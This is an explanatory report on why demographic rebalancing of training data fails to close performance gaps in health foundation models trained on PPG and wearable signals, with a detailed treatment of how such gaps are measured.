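# Why balanced training data does not remove demographic performance gaps in health models trained on physiological signals

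## Foundation models for physiological signals and what rebalancing does

A foundation model for physiological signals is a large machine-learning model that developers first train on recordings of the pulse, the heart or bodily movement, mostly without medical labels, and then adapt to tasks such as estimating heart rate or flagging an irregular rhythm. The recordings come from bedside monitors and consumer watches. These models are often more accurate for some demographic groups than for others, a difference researchers call a performance gap. The usual response is rebalancing, which changes how much each group counts in training so that a group with few recordings has as much influence as a group with many. In several controlled experiments, a gap remained after rebalancing.

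### What the sensors record

Photoplethysmography (PPG) measures the pulse by shining light into the finger or wrist and recording how much passes through or comes back. The reading rises and falls as each heartbeat sends blood into the tissue. According to *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning*, PPG came into clinical use in the 1980s in the pulse oximeter, a finger clip that estimates blood oxygen and heart rate, and has since spread to watches, rings and fitness trackers.

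Electrocardiography (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. According to *CardioFM*, ECG tracks the electrical cycle of the heart muscle, which doctors need for diagnosing rhythm and conduction faults, while PPG tracks the volume of blood pulsing through the arteries, so it also reflects how elastic the arteries are and how well blood reaches the periphery. A watch can record PPG in the background all day but does not collect ECG passively, which is one reason the large wearable datasets consist mainly of PPG.

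The third common sensor, the accelerometer, measures acceleration along three axes. Software uses the readings to count steps and measure other movement, and combines them with the pulse to estimate sleep stage. The readings also help judge how reliable the PPG is, because movement corrupts the optical signal. Fitbit and Pixel watches, for instance, compute blood oxygen only when the accelerometer shows that the wearer is still.

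### Pretraining and adaptation

Diagnoses and laboratory results are expensive to collect and hard to obtain for existing recordings. Developers therefore begin with pretraining, in which the correct answers are derived from the signal itself. They cut the recordings into short windows, each of which serves as one example, and train the model to perform a task on them. Three tasks are common.

In masked reconstruction, the model fills in hidden parts of a signal window. In *HiMAE*, Lee, Tanade and colleagues (2025) trained a Samsung model of the same name on ten-second windows of PPG, dividing each into 200 patches and hiding 80% of them. The training loss is the squared error on the hidden patches alone, so copying the visible signal does not reduce it.

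Next-patch prediction comes from the language models that generate text. In *GPT-PPG*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025) split 30-second windows into 30 one-second patches and trained a model to predict each patch from the ones before it. They first trained it with squared error, but it predicted the middle of the scale whatever the input. They then had it predict a central value and a spread for each data point, and scored it on how probable the true reading was under that prediction.

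Contrastive learning trains a model to give similar internal descriptions to examples that belong together and different descriptions to the rest, without reconstructing the data. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) used two weeks of Apple Watch data from the same person as a matching pair, after randomly deleting part of each week. They decided against reconstruction because it can give too much weight to frequent measurements and too little to rare but informative ones, such as estimated cardiovascular fitness.

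None of these training tasks uses a person's sex, age or ethnicity. Each averages its loss over the examples, so groups that supply more signal have more influence on the result.

Developers adapt a pretrained model to a task in two main ways. In fine-tuning, they continue training the whole model on labelled examples. With a frozen probe, they leave the model unchanged and train only a simple predictor on its outputs. The choice can greatly affect accuracy. On wrist recordings from DaLiA, a public dataset of people going about daily activities, the 85-million-parameter version of GPT-PPG had a mean absolute error (MAE, the average size of the error) of 5.69 beats per minute after full fine-tuning and 8.97 with the pretrained part frozen. Chen and colleagues suspect that the frozen version did worse because wearable recordings differ so much from the hospital data used in pretraining. In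 *Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment*, Kataria, Wu and colleagues (2025) found across 51 tasks that pretraining on PPG, rather than on time series of all kinds, helped mainly when the model stayed frozen, and that full fine-tuning narrowed the advantage. The make-up of the pretraining data therefore seems likely to affect a frozen probe more than a fine-tuned model.

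### Where the recordings come from

GPT-PPG was trained on 2.6 million hours of intensive-care monitoring from more than 24,100 patients at the University of California, San Francisco, recorded between March 2013 and December 2018, which yielded over 200 million windows. These patients are very sick and often medicated. In *Intensive care photoplethysmogram datasets and machine-learning for blood pressure estimation*, Weber-Boisvert, Gosselin and Sandberg (2023) compared 12,000 intensive-care records with 219 taken under controlled conditions to examine whether illness and drugs distort the relation between PPG and blood pressure. They concluded that methods developed on intensive-care data may not generalize. A corpus like GPT-PPG's could have equal numbers of men and women and still mostly represent the pulse of critically ill people. The corpus does come with health records, which would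 normally make it possible to check who is in it.

Google's SensorFM draws on a healthier and far larger population. Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, pretrained it on data from five million users of Fitbit and Pixel watches. According to Liu and McDuff (2026), in *SensorFM*, the users live in more than 100 countries and wore over 20 device models. The model's input is 34 summaries per minute, such as heart rate, steps and skin temperature, rather than the raw pulse wave, which the watches do not keep. Any group difference in the accuracy of the watches' own algorithms is therefore already in the data when pretraining begins.

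Of the people in the pretraining set, 58.6% are female and 40.0% male. The company had self-reported sex, age and weight but did not collect ethnicity, so it could balance this corpus by sex or age band but not by ethnicity. The labelled studies used for adaptation and testing recorded ethnicity, and 78.9% of their 13,985 participants are white and 4.0% Black. The skew depends on the product and on who volunteers. The Apple study that Erturk and colleagues used has over 278,000 participants, about 162,000 of whom supplied the pretraining dataset. Women, older adults and ethnic minorities are among the under-represented groups in that study.

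Lee and colleagues trained HiMAE on about 80,000 hours of PPG from 47,644 people in the United States, Brazil, Bangladesh and South Korea, who wore seven kinds of device. They sought variety in place and hardware to guard against bias, but report that they have no demographic information on individual participants. Without it, nobody can tell what share of the recordings came from women or from people over 70. A developer could still test the finished model on another dataset that records such traits, and might find a gap. But the developer could not trace the gap to the make-up of the training data, or reweight that data by group to see if the gap closes.

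### What rebalancing changes

Developers can rebalance training data by collecting data from more people in the smaller group. They can also resample existing data, either drawing the smaller group's examples more often or leaving out some of the larger group's. Or they can keep every example and give errors on the smaller group's examples more weight during training. Of these methods, only collecting more data adds new people to the training set.

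The standard weight is the inverse of a group's frequency. With two groups, an example from a group that makes up a share f of the training data receives

w = 1/(2f).

A group's total influence is its share of the data, f, times its weight, 1/(2f), which is always one half. Suppose that groups A and B have average losses L_A and L_B, where loss is the penalty that training is meant to reduce. Unweighted training minimises f_A·L_A + f_B·L_B, while weighted training minimises ½L_A + ½L_B. Weighting makes the two losses count equally but doesn't require them to be equal, and one may well be much larger than the other at the minimum.

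*FairTune* (Panchumarthi, Kataria and colleagues, 2025) applied this weight by sex while fine-tuning GPT-PPG to estimate heart rate. It used three datasets: MIMIC, from intensive care; DaLiA; and BUT-PPG, in which people held a fingertip over a smartphone camera. The group shares in the paper give the following weights.

| Dataset | Female share of windows | Weight, female | Weight, male |
|---|---|---|---|
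| MIMIC | 62.3% | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| DaLiA | 54.3% | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| BUT-PPG | 51.1% | 0.98 | 1.02 |

In practice, the weights set each window's chance of being sampled, and the loss was unchanged. MIMIC has 6,804 windows from women and 4,123 from men. In a training pass with as many draws as there are windows, about half the draws, or about 5,460, now come from men. The average male window therefore appears 1.33 times, but the model sees no additional windows from men.

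For BUT-PPG the weights are so close to 1 that the procedure changes almost nothing. The two-point difference between men's and women's shares of the dataset can hardly be the cause of a gap between them in a model trained on it, and the gap Panchumarthi and colleagues measured barely changed after rebalancing.

Rebalancing has the opposite problem when groups are very unequal in size. Black participants make up 4.0% of SensorFM's labelled studies. If a developer weighted the data so that they counted as much in total as everyone else, each Black participant would receive a weight of about 12 and each other participant about 0.52. Half of the training objective would then depend on 563 people, and an unusual heart or a wrong label among them would count more than twenty times as much as one in the larger group.

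### Where balance applies, and what it counts

"We balanced the data" can describe several different procedures, depending partly on the stage of training at which the balancing was done. *FairTune* balanced only the fine-tuning data, after the model had already learned its general features from the San Francisco intensive-care corpus, whose demographic mix was that of the hospital's patients. Balancing can change even less when the model is frozen and only a probe is trained. SensorFM's probes are linear predictors that use 50 numbers per person, so balancing their training examples can change how they combine those numbers but not what the numbers represent.

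Balancing the test set, unlike balancing the training set, does not change the model. If a model has an error of 8 beats per minute for women and 12 for men, its overall error is about 9.5 on a test set that is 62.3% female and 10 on a balanced one. The gap is 4 in both cases. A balanced test set does help measure the smaller group's error more precisely, and it stops the larger group from dominating the overall figure.

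*FairTune* measures each group's share of the data in windows, not people. Windows from one person resemble each other, so a dataset with a thousand windows from five men and a thousand from five hundred women is balanced by window count but covers far more of the variety among women.

Recruiting equal numbers of people from each group does not guarantee equal numbers of windows. Lee and colleagues kept only segments that passed a signal-quality check, and Narayanswamy and colleagues dropped windows with more than 80% of the data missing. If one group's recordings fail such checks more often, a study that recruited equally will train on fewer windows from that group.

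A developer may also want balance on several traits at once, since a dataset can have equal numbers of men and women, and of younger and older people, but almost no older women. Each added trait leaves fewer people in each combination. Two sexes, four age bands, four bands of body-mass index and five ethnic groups make 160 combinations, and SensorFM's labelled studies include only 19 people aged 80 or over. Even the categories of a single trait can be too small. In the hospital PPG dataset behind *Deriving Health Metrics from the Photoplethysmogram* (2026), the category for Caribbean Island patients has one member, and those for American Indian or Alaska Native and for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients have two each. The researchers merged these categories, with 17 multiracial patients, into "other". That is a sensible way to get stable statistics, but the people in the merged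 group have little in common. Weighting the original categories by inverse frequency instead would have trained the model repeatedly on the same one or two people.

For disease prediction, the count that matters may be the number of people in each combination of demographic group and diagnosis. Suppose a training set has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 50 of the women and 150 of the men have atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The set is balanced by sex, but it contains three male cases for every female one, so a model could learn that being male is itself a sign of the disease. Balancing all four combinations of sex and diagnosis would remove that association, provided there are enough cases. Often there are too few. *Deriving Health Metrics from the Photoplethysmogram*, for example, reports results by ethnicity but has no figure for atrial flutter, a related rhythm disorder,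 among Asian or Hispanic patients.

### The argument for equal numbers

The argument for rebalancing is simple and strong. Training minimises average loss, and the group with more examples contributes more to that average. When a model cannot fit both groups well, it ends up closer to the best fit for the larger one. Weighting the groups equally removes this pull, so accuracy should be equal.

That last step assumes that unequal numbers caused the gap and that the model has to trade accuracy in one group against accuracy in the other. A model flexible enough to fit both groups may change very little when the weights change. The smaller group must include enough different people for the model to learn general patterns from the extra weight. Recordings must carry as much information about the body in one group as in the other, and the diagnoses or reference readings must be equally accurate,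 because adding weight to a wrong label makes the model fit the error more closely. The model must detect the condition itself rather than a trait that happened to accompany it in the training data. The groups must also be equally hard to predict, which they won't be if one is older, more ill or more active during recording. Finally, the developer must have balanced the right unit, at the stage where the gap arose, using people who resemble those the model will be used on later.

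## How performance gaps between groups are measured

Whether researchers find a gap, and whether they find that rebalancing has closed it, depends on what they measure. For a model that estimates heart rate, they can measure the error in beats per minute. A model that predicts disease can rank people's risk in the wrong order, raise false alarms, miss cases or estimate risk inaccurately, and it can perform well on one of these measures and badly on another for the same group.

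### Errors in estimated values

For heart rate, blood pressure and similar quantities, researchers usually compute the MAE separately for each group. The signed gap between women and men is

Δ = MAE(women) − MAE(men),

so a positive value means that the model is less accurate for women. The absolute gap, |Δ|, drops the sign. Panchumarthi and colleagues use it as their "fairness gap".

An absolute gap doesn't show which group has the higher error. Kataria and colleagues found that errors were generally lower for women on MIMIC and BUT-PPG but consistently higher for women on DaLiA, regardless of the model or the mix of sexes in the training data. Reported as absolute gaps, these results would look like one persistent problem. Similarly, if rebalancing changed the gap (women's error minus men's) from +2 to −2 beats per minute, the absolute gap would stay at 2 and rebalancing would appear to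 have had no effect, even though it had moved the disadvantage from women to men.

An absolute gap also cannot be negative, so random error pushes it upwards. If the true gap is zero and the estimate has a normally distributed error with standard error s, the expected absolute gap is s√(2/π), or about 0.8s. With a standard error of 1 beat per minute, a model equally accurate for both sexes will show an absolute gap of 0.8 beats per minute on average. Averaging Δ over several training runs lets random differences between runs cancel out, but averaging |Δ| does not.

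The MAE has limitations too, because it ignores the direction of errors. Two groups can each have an MAE of 5 beats per minute when the model reads 5 beats too high for everyone in one group and errs in both directions in the other. Only the constant error is easy to correct, and detecting it requires the average signed error in each group. The MAE also depends on whether errors are averaged over windows or over people. If one woman contributes 900 windows with an error of 4 and another contributes 100 windows with an error of 14, the average is 5 over windows and 9 over women.

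### Ranking people and setting a threshold

A disease model gives each person a score. The AUROC is the probability that a random person with the disease scores higher than a random person without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Researchers usually compute the AUROC within each group and call the difference between groups the AUROC gap. Because each comparison is between two members of the same group, a group's AUROC stays the same if all its scores shift by the same amount.

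In use, though, a device or hospital has to act on the score, and it normally flags everyone above a single threshold. Two further measures describe what happens then. The true-positive rate, also called sensitivity, is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags. The false-positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it flags:

sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN),

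where TP and FP are the numbers of correct and false alarms, FN is the number of missed cases and TN the number of people correctly left alone. If one group's scores are all slightly lower, fewer of its members cross the threshold. Its sensitivity and its false-positive rate both fall, and its AUROC does not change.

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) trained 117 simple classifiers on the outputs of nine image models to detect 13 findings in chest X-rays. They set each classifier's threshold to catch 80% of the positive images in validation data. Within each of two US hospitals, no classifier had a statistically significant AUROC gap between race groups. But at the shared threshold, false-positive rates differed significantly between race groups in 107 of the 117 classifiers at one hospital and in 54 at the other.

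Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the typical classifier raised a false alarm on 28 of every 100 X-rays without the finding for White patients and on 13 of 100 for Hispanic or Latino patients. It caught 70 of every 100 X-rays with the finding for White patients and 50 of 100 for Hispanic or Latino patients. Which group the classifiers appear to work better for therefore depends on whether false alarms or missed findings are compared.

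A nonsignificant AUROC gap does not prove that the groups' AUROCs were equal. At that hospital, the median observed gap was 0.060, but a gap typically had to exceed about 0.082 for the test to detect it.

### A mortality model that looked good and missed deaths

Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, show how badly a choice of measure can mislead. They trained a neural network to predict which intensive-care patients would die, using MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records rather than raw signals. The training data covered 17,883 stays and the test data covered 4,400, of which 494 ended in death.

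The researchers compared the unmodified model with four altered versions. The first had no access to demographic attributes, the second used reweighted training examples, and the third used temperature scaling, which corrects the model's predicted probabilities. For the fourth, they reduced every combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance to the size of the smallest, then retrained only the final layers on this balanced data.

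Reweighting had a median sensitivity of about 0.15 to 0.45 across ethnic groups, against roughly 0.70 to 0.96 for the baseline and the other methods, even though its accuracy and AUROC were high and its false-positive rate was close to zero in every group. With a sensitivity of 0.30, a model would miss about 346 of 494 deaths, compared with about 99 at a sensitivity of 0.80.

Most patients survive, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would be right for 88.8% of the test stays while identifying none of the deaths. Its sensitivity and false-positive rate would both be zero in every group, so neither measure would show a gap. A gap means little unless it is reported with each group's values.

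AUROC stayed high because it does not depend on the threshold, which was 0.5 throughout. Reweighting probably lowered most scores without greatly changing their order. If so, a lower threshold would recover many of the missed deaths. Al Noman and colleagues do not rank the methods for clinical use. They argue that a ranking would require a clinically meaningful threshold or a stated penalty for each type of error.

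The version with balanced final layers avoided this defect. Its median false-positive rate fell from about 0.31 to 0.23 for patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, and from about 0.23 to 0.18 for those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. This narrowed the gap between the groups from about 8 percentage points to 5, while sensitivity stayed at around 0.8 or higher.

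### Whether a stated risk means the same in each group

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often the condition occurs. For example, about 20% of the people to whom it assigns a 20% risk should turn out to have the condition. Researchers check calibration separately within each group. If 10% of women and 25% of men with a predicted risk of 20% have the condition, that prediction overstates the risk for women and understates it for men.

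Calibration is a poor measure of how well a model distinguishes people who are ill from people who are not. A model that gives every woman the average risk for women, and every man the average risk for men, is perfectly calibrated in both groups but cannot identify which women or men are ill. Calibration can also change without affecting how well a model separates the two. For example, temperature scaling divides every score, expressed as log-odds, by the same positive number. This changes the stated risks but not their order or the side of 0.5 on which each one falls, so AUROC stays the same, as do sensitivity and the false-positive rate at that threshold. When a condition is more common in one group than in another, a model generally cannot be calibrated in both and also have equal error rates, for reasons explained in the later discussion of real differences between groups.

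### Why the ratio of positive predictions is not a measure of accuracy

Some studies report disparate impact, the share of one group that the model flags divided by the share of another group that it flags. A common rule treats a ratio below 0.80 as unfair. *FairHealth* (Yesmin, 2026) reports a ratio of 0.23 between the sexes for a model that detects heart attacks from ECG recordings, and 0.71 after a procedure meant to remove information about sex from the model's internal features.

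The calculation uses only the predictions, not the diagnoses. Suppose that 5 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men in a test set have had a heart attack. A model that identified all 25 and nobody else would have a ratio of 0.25, below the 0.80 needed to pass. To pass while identifying all 20 men, it would have to flag 16 women, at least 11 of them wrongly. A model that flagged 12 women and 12 men at random would have a perfect ratio of 1.

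A ratio of 0.23 could mean that the ECG model missed many women's heart attacks, that heart attacks were much more common among the men in the data, or both. Sensitivity and false-positive rates by sex would help distinguish between these explanations, but *FairHealth* reports neither alongside the ratio. The rise to 0.71 is also ambiguous, since a model can raise the ratio by detecting more heart attacks in women or by wrongly flagging more healthy women.

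A model can also flag equal shares of two groups but be less accurate for one of them. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) replicated models that predict bleeding in people taking common antidepressants. The share of people flagged differed little between groups, but sensitivity differed much more. Only 5.2% of the 12,850 participants had a bleed, so the models could miss a much larger proportion of bleeds in one group than in another with little effect on the share flagged in each group.

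### Worst groups and combinations of traits

With more than two groups, researchers often report the worst group's result or the difference between the best and the worst. For a public benchmark of wearable models, *OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports each model's lowest skill score among four groups: women, men, people under 40 and people aged 40 or over. The skill score is the percentage by which a model reduces error relative to a simple reference model, averaged over tasks.

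A worst-group score prevents good results in a large group from hiding poor results in a small one. But a skill score measures how much a model reduces error relative to a reference model, and the reference model's error can differ between groups. If the reference has an error of 10 for women and 5 for men, and a new model has errors of 7 and 4, the skill scores are 30% for women and 20% for men, which makes men the worst group even though the new model is more accurate for them.

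Comparing groups by a single trait can also hide differences within each group. Al Noman and colleagues divided their patients into 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance. The table shows some of the results for the version with balanced final layers. The intervals were calculated here from the published figures using the Wilson method, a standard method for proportions based on small counts.

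| Group | Patients | Deaths | Deaths flagged | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Black patients | 472 | 41 | 33 | 0.80 | 0.66–0.90 |
| Black women, Medicare | 113 | 18 | 17 | 0.94 | 0.74–0.99 |
| Black men, Medicare | 81 | 11 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.43–0.90 |
| Black women, other insurance | 106 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.12–0.77 |
| White men, Medicare | 797 | 101 | 79 | 0.78 | 0.69–0.85 |

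Sensitivity was 0.80 for Black patients as a whole but 0.40 for the 106 Black women with other insurance. The overall figure may therefore hide large differences between subgroups, but the estimate for these women is imprecise because sensitivity is calculated only from patients who died, and only five of them did. Correctly predicting one more death would have raised their sensitivity to 0.60.

The 30 combinations held between 9 and 817 patients, with a median of 45.5, and the median number of deaths was five. Only ten combinations had at least 100 patients and at least five deaths, and none of those ten consisted of Asian or Hispanic patients. Sensitivity varied even among large groups, from 0.68 to 0.78 across four combinations of White patients with more than 500 people each. The single figure of 0.75 for White patients does not show this variation.

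Across all 30 groups, sensitivity ranged from 0.33 to 1.00. Some spread of this kind is inevitable. If 30 groups had five deaths each and a model's true sensitivity were 0.80 in all of them, each group would have a 5.8% chance of showing a sensitivity of 0.40 or less, and there would be an 83% chance that at least one group did.

When groups are divided into smaller ones, gaps in error rates can only grow or stay the same. The sensitivity for all women, for example, is a weighted average of the sensitivities for Black women, White women and so on, so the lowest of these must be at or below the average and the highest at or above it. In a model of stroke risk, Souligne and Subbian found a sensitivity gap of 0.018 between race groups and 0.032 between genders, but 0.094 between combinations of the two. They then estimated how large the gaps would be if group membership were random. Most of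 the observed gaps, in this model and in the bleeding models, were about that large. A larger intersectional gap is therefore weak evidence of unequal performance until it has been compared with the gap expected by chance, although a gap no larger than chance doesn't show that the model works equally well for every combination.

### Windows are not people

The five deaths in one combination came from five different patients, but in signal datasets many windows come from the same person, and the model's errors on them tend to be correlated. If the sensor fits one woman's wrist badly, or her heartbeat is irregular, the model will probably be wrong on most of her windows.

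Statisticians express the resulting loss of information as the design effect,

D = 1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of windows per person and r is the correlation between the errors on two windows from the same person. Dividing the number of windows by D gives the number of independent observations that would carry the same information. If r is 0, every window counts in full. If r is 1, each person counts once, however long the recording.

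If a study records 300 windows from each of 20 women, and the correlation r between errors from the same woman is 0.3, the design effect D is 1 + 299 × 0.3 = 90.7. The 6,000 windows then give about as much information as 66 independent observations. If the errors have a standard deviation of 8 beats per minute, an analyst who treats the windows as independent will report a margin of ±0.2 beats per minute for the average error, when the correct margin is about ±1.9. The margin for the gap between these women and 20 men recorded in the same way is about ±2.7, so an observed gap of 2 beats per minute could easily be chance.

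Longer recordings hardly increase the effective sample size, which stays at 66 when each woman contributes 600 windows instead of 300. Including 40 women instead of 20 doubles it to 132.

Lotfinia and colleagues measured how often treating X-rays from the same patient as independent produces false differences between groups. They shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any difference between groups was due to chance, and ran significance tests at the 5% level. A sound test should find a difference about 5% of the time. When they treated every X-ray as independent, 52% of the tests for false-positive rates were significant, as were 21% of those for sensitivity and 13% of those for AUROC. The data from their two hospitals had only three or four images per patient on average, far fewer than the windows per person in most signal datasets.

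The remedy is to resample people. The analyst draws participants at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample has as many participants as the original. Each draw includes all of that participant's windows, and anyone drawn twice counts twice. The analyst computes the gap in this sample and repeats the process, typically 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting gaps forms the confidence interval. When Lotfinia and colleagues resampled patients this way, the share of false positives in the shuffled data fell to 5% for false-positive rates and about 6% for the other two measures.

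A confidence interval is not enough to show that a gap between the best and worst of several groups is real, because the measured gap is above zero even when the model performs equally well for all of them. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore used the resamples to estimate the gap expected by chance. For AUROC at the first hospital, the chance gap was typically 0.046, which accounts for most of the observed gap of 0.060.

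Resampling people does not show how much the gap can change when the same model is retrained with different random starting values, so a study also needs several training runs. Resampling also does not correct for differences between the places where the groups were recorded. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from both hospitals, 40 of the 117 classifiers had a significant AUROC gap by race, although no classifier had a significant gap within either hospital. All the Hispanic patients came from one hospital and most of the Asian patients from the other, so part of the apparent gap between races was a gap between hospitals. In signal data, differences between devices could have the same effect.

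A change in a gap is somewhat easier to measure than the gap itself. If researchers use the same people to test the models trained on the original and rebalanced data, an unusual participant affects both results, and much of that effect cancels in the comparison.

None of these methods can make up for having too few patients from a group. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (Feeney, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested two models that detect a narrowed heart valve in ultrasound scans. The dataset had 599 scans: 505 from White patients, 43 from Asian, 27 from Black and 17 from Latino patients, and 7 from patients with no recorded race. Each of the three test sets had three to eight scans from each of the smaller groups.

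One model had an average AUROC of 0.95 for White patients (95% interval 0.87 to 1.00) and 0.52, about the same as chance, for Black patients (0.00 to 1.00). The intervals for Asian and Latino patients also ran from 0 to 1, the whole range that an AUROC can take. In a second analysis, which measured accuracy on three levels of severity, the interval for White patients spanned 21 percentage points and those for the other groups spanned between 67 and 100. Feeney and colleagues conclude that there is not enough evidence that the models are suitable for these groups, though the data do not show that they are unsuitable either.

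### How studies record who belongs to a group

All these measures assume that each participant's recorded group is correct. Sex is usually the most complete attribute, but the records that Feeney and colleagues used had only male and female options and no separate entry for gender. A model's error for transgender or intersex patients therefore can't be calculated from them. One dataset's documentation lists the attribute as "genotypical sex" but gives no genotyping method.

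Recorded race is less consistent. A hospital may record it at each admission, and the entries for one person can disagree. Feeney and colleagues and Lotfinia and colleagues both used the most frequent entry. A single category also represents people of mixed ancestry poorly, and broad categories combine people with different risks. "Asian", for example, includes South Asians, who have a higher risk of cardiovascular disease. "Other" can be even less informative. When Feeney and colleagues checked the records of patients with that label in one dataset, they found that most were Asian or had no recorded race.

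Race is an indirect measure of skin tone, which affects optical sensors. Melanin in the skin absorbs some of the light that PPG depends on, and people who report the same race can have very different amounts of it. Race may still matter for other reasons, such as differences in health care, so a study may need to measure both.

The Fitzpatrick scale, the most common skin scale in medicine, has six types, from I (palest) to VI (darkest). Dermatologists devised it to describe how readily skin burns and tans, and it makes few distinctions among darker tones. The newer Monk scale has ten shades, which an observer matches to the skin by eye. Both scales depend on the judgement of the person who assigns the category, and on the lighting if they work from a photograph.

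An instrument avoids this by measuring the light that skin reflects. A common summary of the reading is the individual typology angle,

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π,

where L* is lightness on a scale from 0 to 100 and b* is the position between blue and yellow. A larger angle means lighter skin. The researcher can take the reading at the wrist, where the watch sits, and can repeat it in another season, when the skin may be more or less tanned. It also gives a continuous value, so the analyst can examine how error changes with skin tone without first dividing people into groups.

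Even a better skin-type scale needs enough people in each category. Lotfinia and colleagues merged the six Fitzpatrick types into three pairs for their analysis of skin images, and types V and VI together accounted for only 689 of 5,000 test images. They found no significant difference by skin type, but an AUROC gap typically had to exceed 0.074 to be significant. The skin-cancer study *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) compared models within groups defined by both skin type and age. Among people under 65 with type I skin, two of the models differed in AUROC by 0.247, with an interval from −0.049 to 0.543, which is compatible with one model being slightly worse than the other or much better.

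### What wearable model papers report

TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for papers on clinical prediction models, includes reporting performance in key subgroups. Recent papers on wearable foundation models vary widely in how closely they follow it.

Erturk and colleagues provide one of the more thorough breakdowns, with an appendix that gives AUROCs and confidence intervals by ethnicity, sex and age for tasks such as identifying smokers and respiratory infections. They left some ethnic groups out of the pregnancy results because the numbers were extremely small. Even in a study of this size, estimates for small groups are imprecise. In one table, the main model's AUROC for 279 Middle Eastern participants has a confidence interval of 0.691 to 0.843.

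Schuetz and colleagues report worst-group scores, with intervals, alongside the overall scores in their main results. For filling in missing sensor data, women had the lowest score of the four groups with 14 of the 15 methods tested. The cohort is 77% male, so a shortage of women's data could explain this pattern, but the scores alone cannot establish the cause. Schuetz and colleagues give no results by ethnicity because only 3,769 of the 11,894 participants had reported it. Of those who did, 82% were white.

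Narayanswamy and colleagues evaluate SensorFM on 35 tasks, and the main text of their paper gives results for the participants as a whole. The paper lists "subgroup-specific validation" as future work. The precision of a measured gap depends on the size of the labelled studies and, for any one disease, on the number of participants who have it, so the far larger pretraining set does not by itself make the measurement more precise.

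Another Google model, SensorWM, forecasts how a person's wearable readings would respond to changes in sleep and exercise. In the main text, Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026) describe their participants by sex, age and body-mass index, but not by race or ethnicity. One of their cohorts is 22,748 people from All of Us, a US research programme that collects data on race and that Souligne and Subbian used for their audits.

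Heart-rate studies tend to compare only women and men. Panchumarthi et al. and Kataria et al. both do this, and their experiments provide much of the direct evidence on rebalancing signal models. That evidence is far more about sex than about skin tone, ethnicity or age.

### What a sound report of a gap must contain

- The result for each group, and the signed gap between them.
- For disease prediction, the AUROC, the sensitivity and false-positive rate at the threshold in use, and calibration, all by group.
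- The number of people in each group, and the number with the condition, as well as the number of windows.
- Confidence intervals from resampling participants, and results from several training runs.
- For a worst-group result or a best-minus-worst gap, the value that chance alone would produce.
- Who recorded each trait, on what scale, and for how many participants it is missing.
- Separate results for each hospital or device, and for combinations of traits that have enough people.
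- For any claim about rebalancing, all of these figures before and after, on the same test participants.

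## What happened when the training data were rebalanced

The most direct test of rebalancing is to train the same model several times on equal amounts of data, changing only each group's share, and measure the gap each time. Kataria and colleagues did this for women and men with models that estimate heart rate from PPG.

### Three mixes of women and men

The study fine-tuned four foundation models. MOMENT and Chronos-2 are general time-series models, pretrained on records from many fields, such as weather, traffic and finance. GPT-PPG and MOMENT-PPG were pretrained on the San Francisco intensive-care recordings. MOMENT-PPG differs from MOMENT only in its pretraining data.

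The researchers trained each model on windows that were 20%, 50% or 80% female, kept the total number of windows constant, and repeated the training with three random seeds. They trained on either MIMIC or BUT-PPG and tested on MIMIC, BUT-PPG or DaLiA, for six train-test combinations. They used DaLiA only for testing because it has just 15 participants. Every test set was half female.

Balanced training produced the smallest absolute gap in 7 of 24 cases, two of them ties. These were two of the six directions for MOMENT, three for Chronos-2, and one each for GPT-PPG and MOMENT-PPG. Picking one of the three mixes at random each time would do about as well, with 8 of 24 on average. Balanced training produced the lowest overall error in only 5 of 24 cases.

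Chronos-2, trained and tested on BUT-PPG, is one of the seven cases where the balanced mix had the smallest gap. The errors for women and men below were calculated for this report from the published overall error and gap, assuming that half of the test windows came from women.

| Training mix, women to men | Overall MAE | MAE, women | MAE, men | Gap (women − men) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:80 | 5.24 | 4.4 | 6.0 | −1.60 |
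| 50:50 | 6.45 | 5.9 | 7.0 | −1.19 |
| 80:20 | 7.97 | 7.3 | 8.6 | −1.33 |

The balanced model had the smallest gap but was less accurate for both sexes than the model trained mostly on men. Women had their lowest error when they supplied only a fifth of the training data, so a shortage of women's windows can't have limited the model's accuracy.

The spread of heart rates in BUT-PPG may explain this odd result. According to Panchumarthi and colleagues, the middle half of men's readings runs from 67 to 87 beats per minute, and the middle half of women's from 70 to 83. A mostly male training set therefore covers a wider range of heart rates, which could reduce the model's error for both men and women. When Chronos-2 was trained on BUT-PPG and tested on other datasets, its error also rose with the share of women in the training data, from 9.22 to 12.91 on MIMIC and from 11.01 to 14.15 on DaLiA.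 The other three models show this pattern weakly or not at all, so this is only a possible explanation.

On DaLiA, women had larger errors than men with every model, training set and sex ratio in the training data. Raising women's share of the training windows from 20% to 80% narrowed the gap in six of eight cases, as expected if under-representation is part of the problem. But the largest reduction, from 3.94 to 3.37 beats per minute, removed only about a seventh of the gap. In the other two cases, both with GPT-PPG, the gap started at about 9 and 14 beats per minute and grew slightly.

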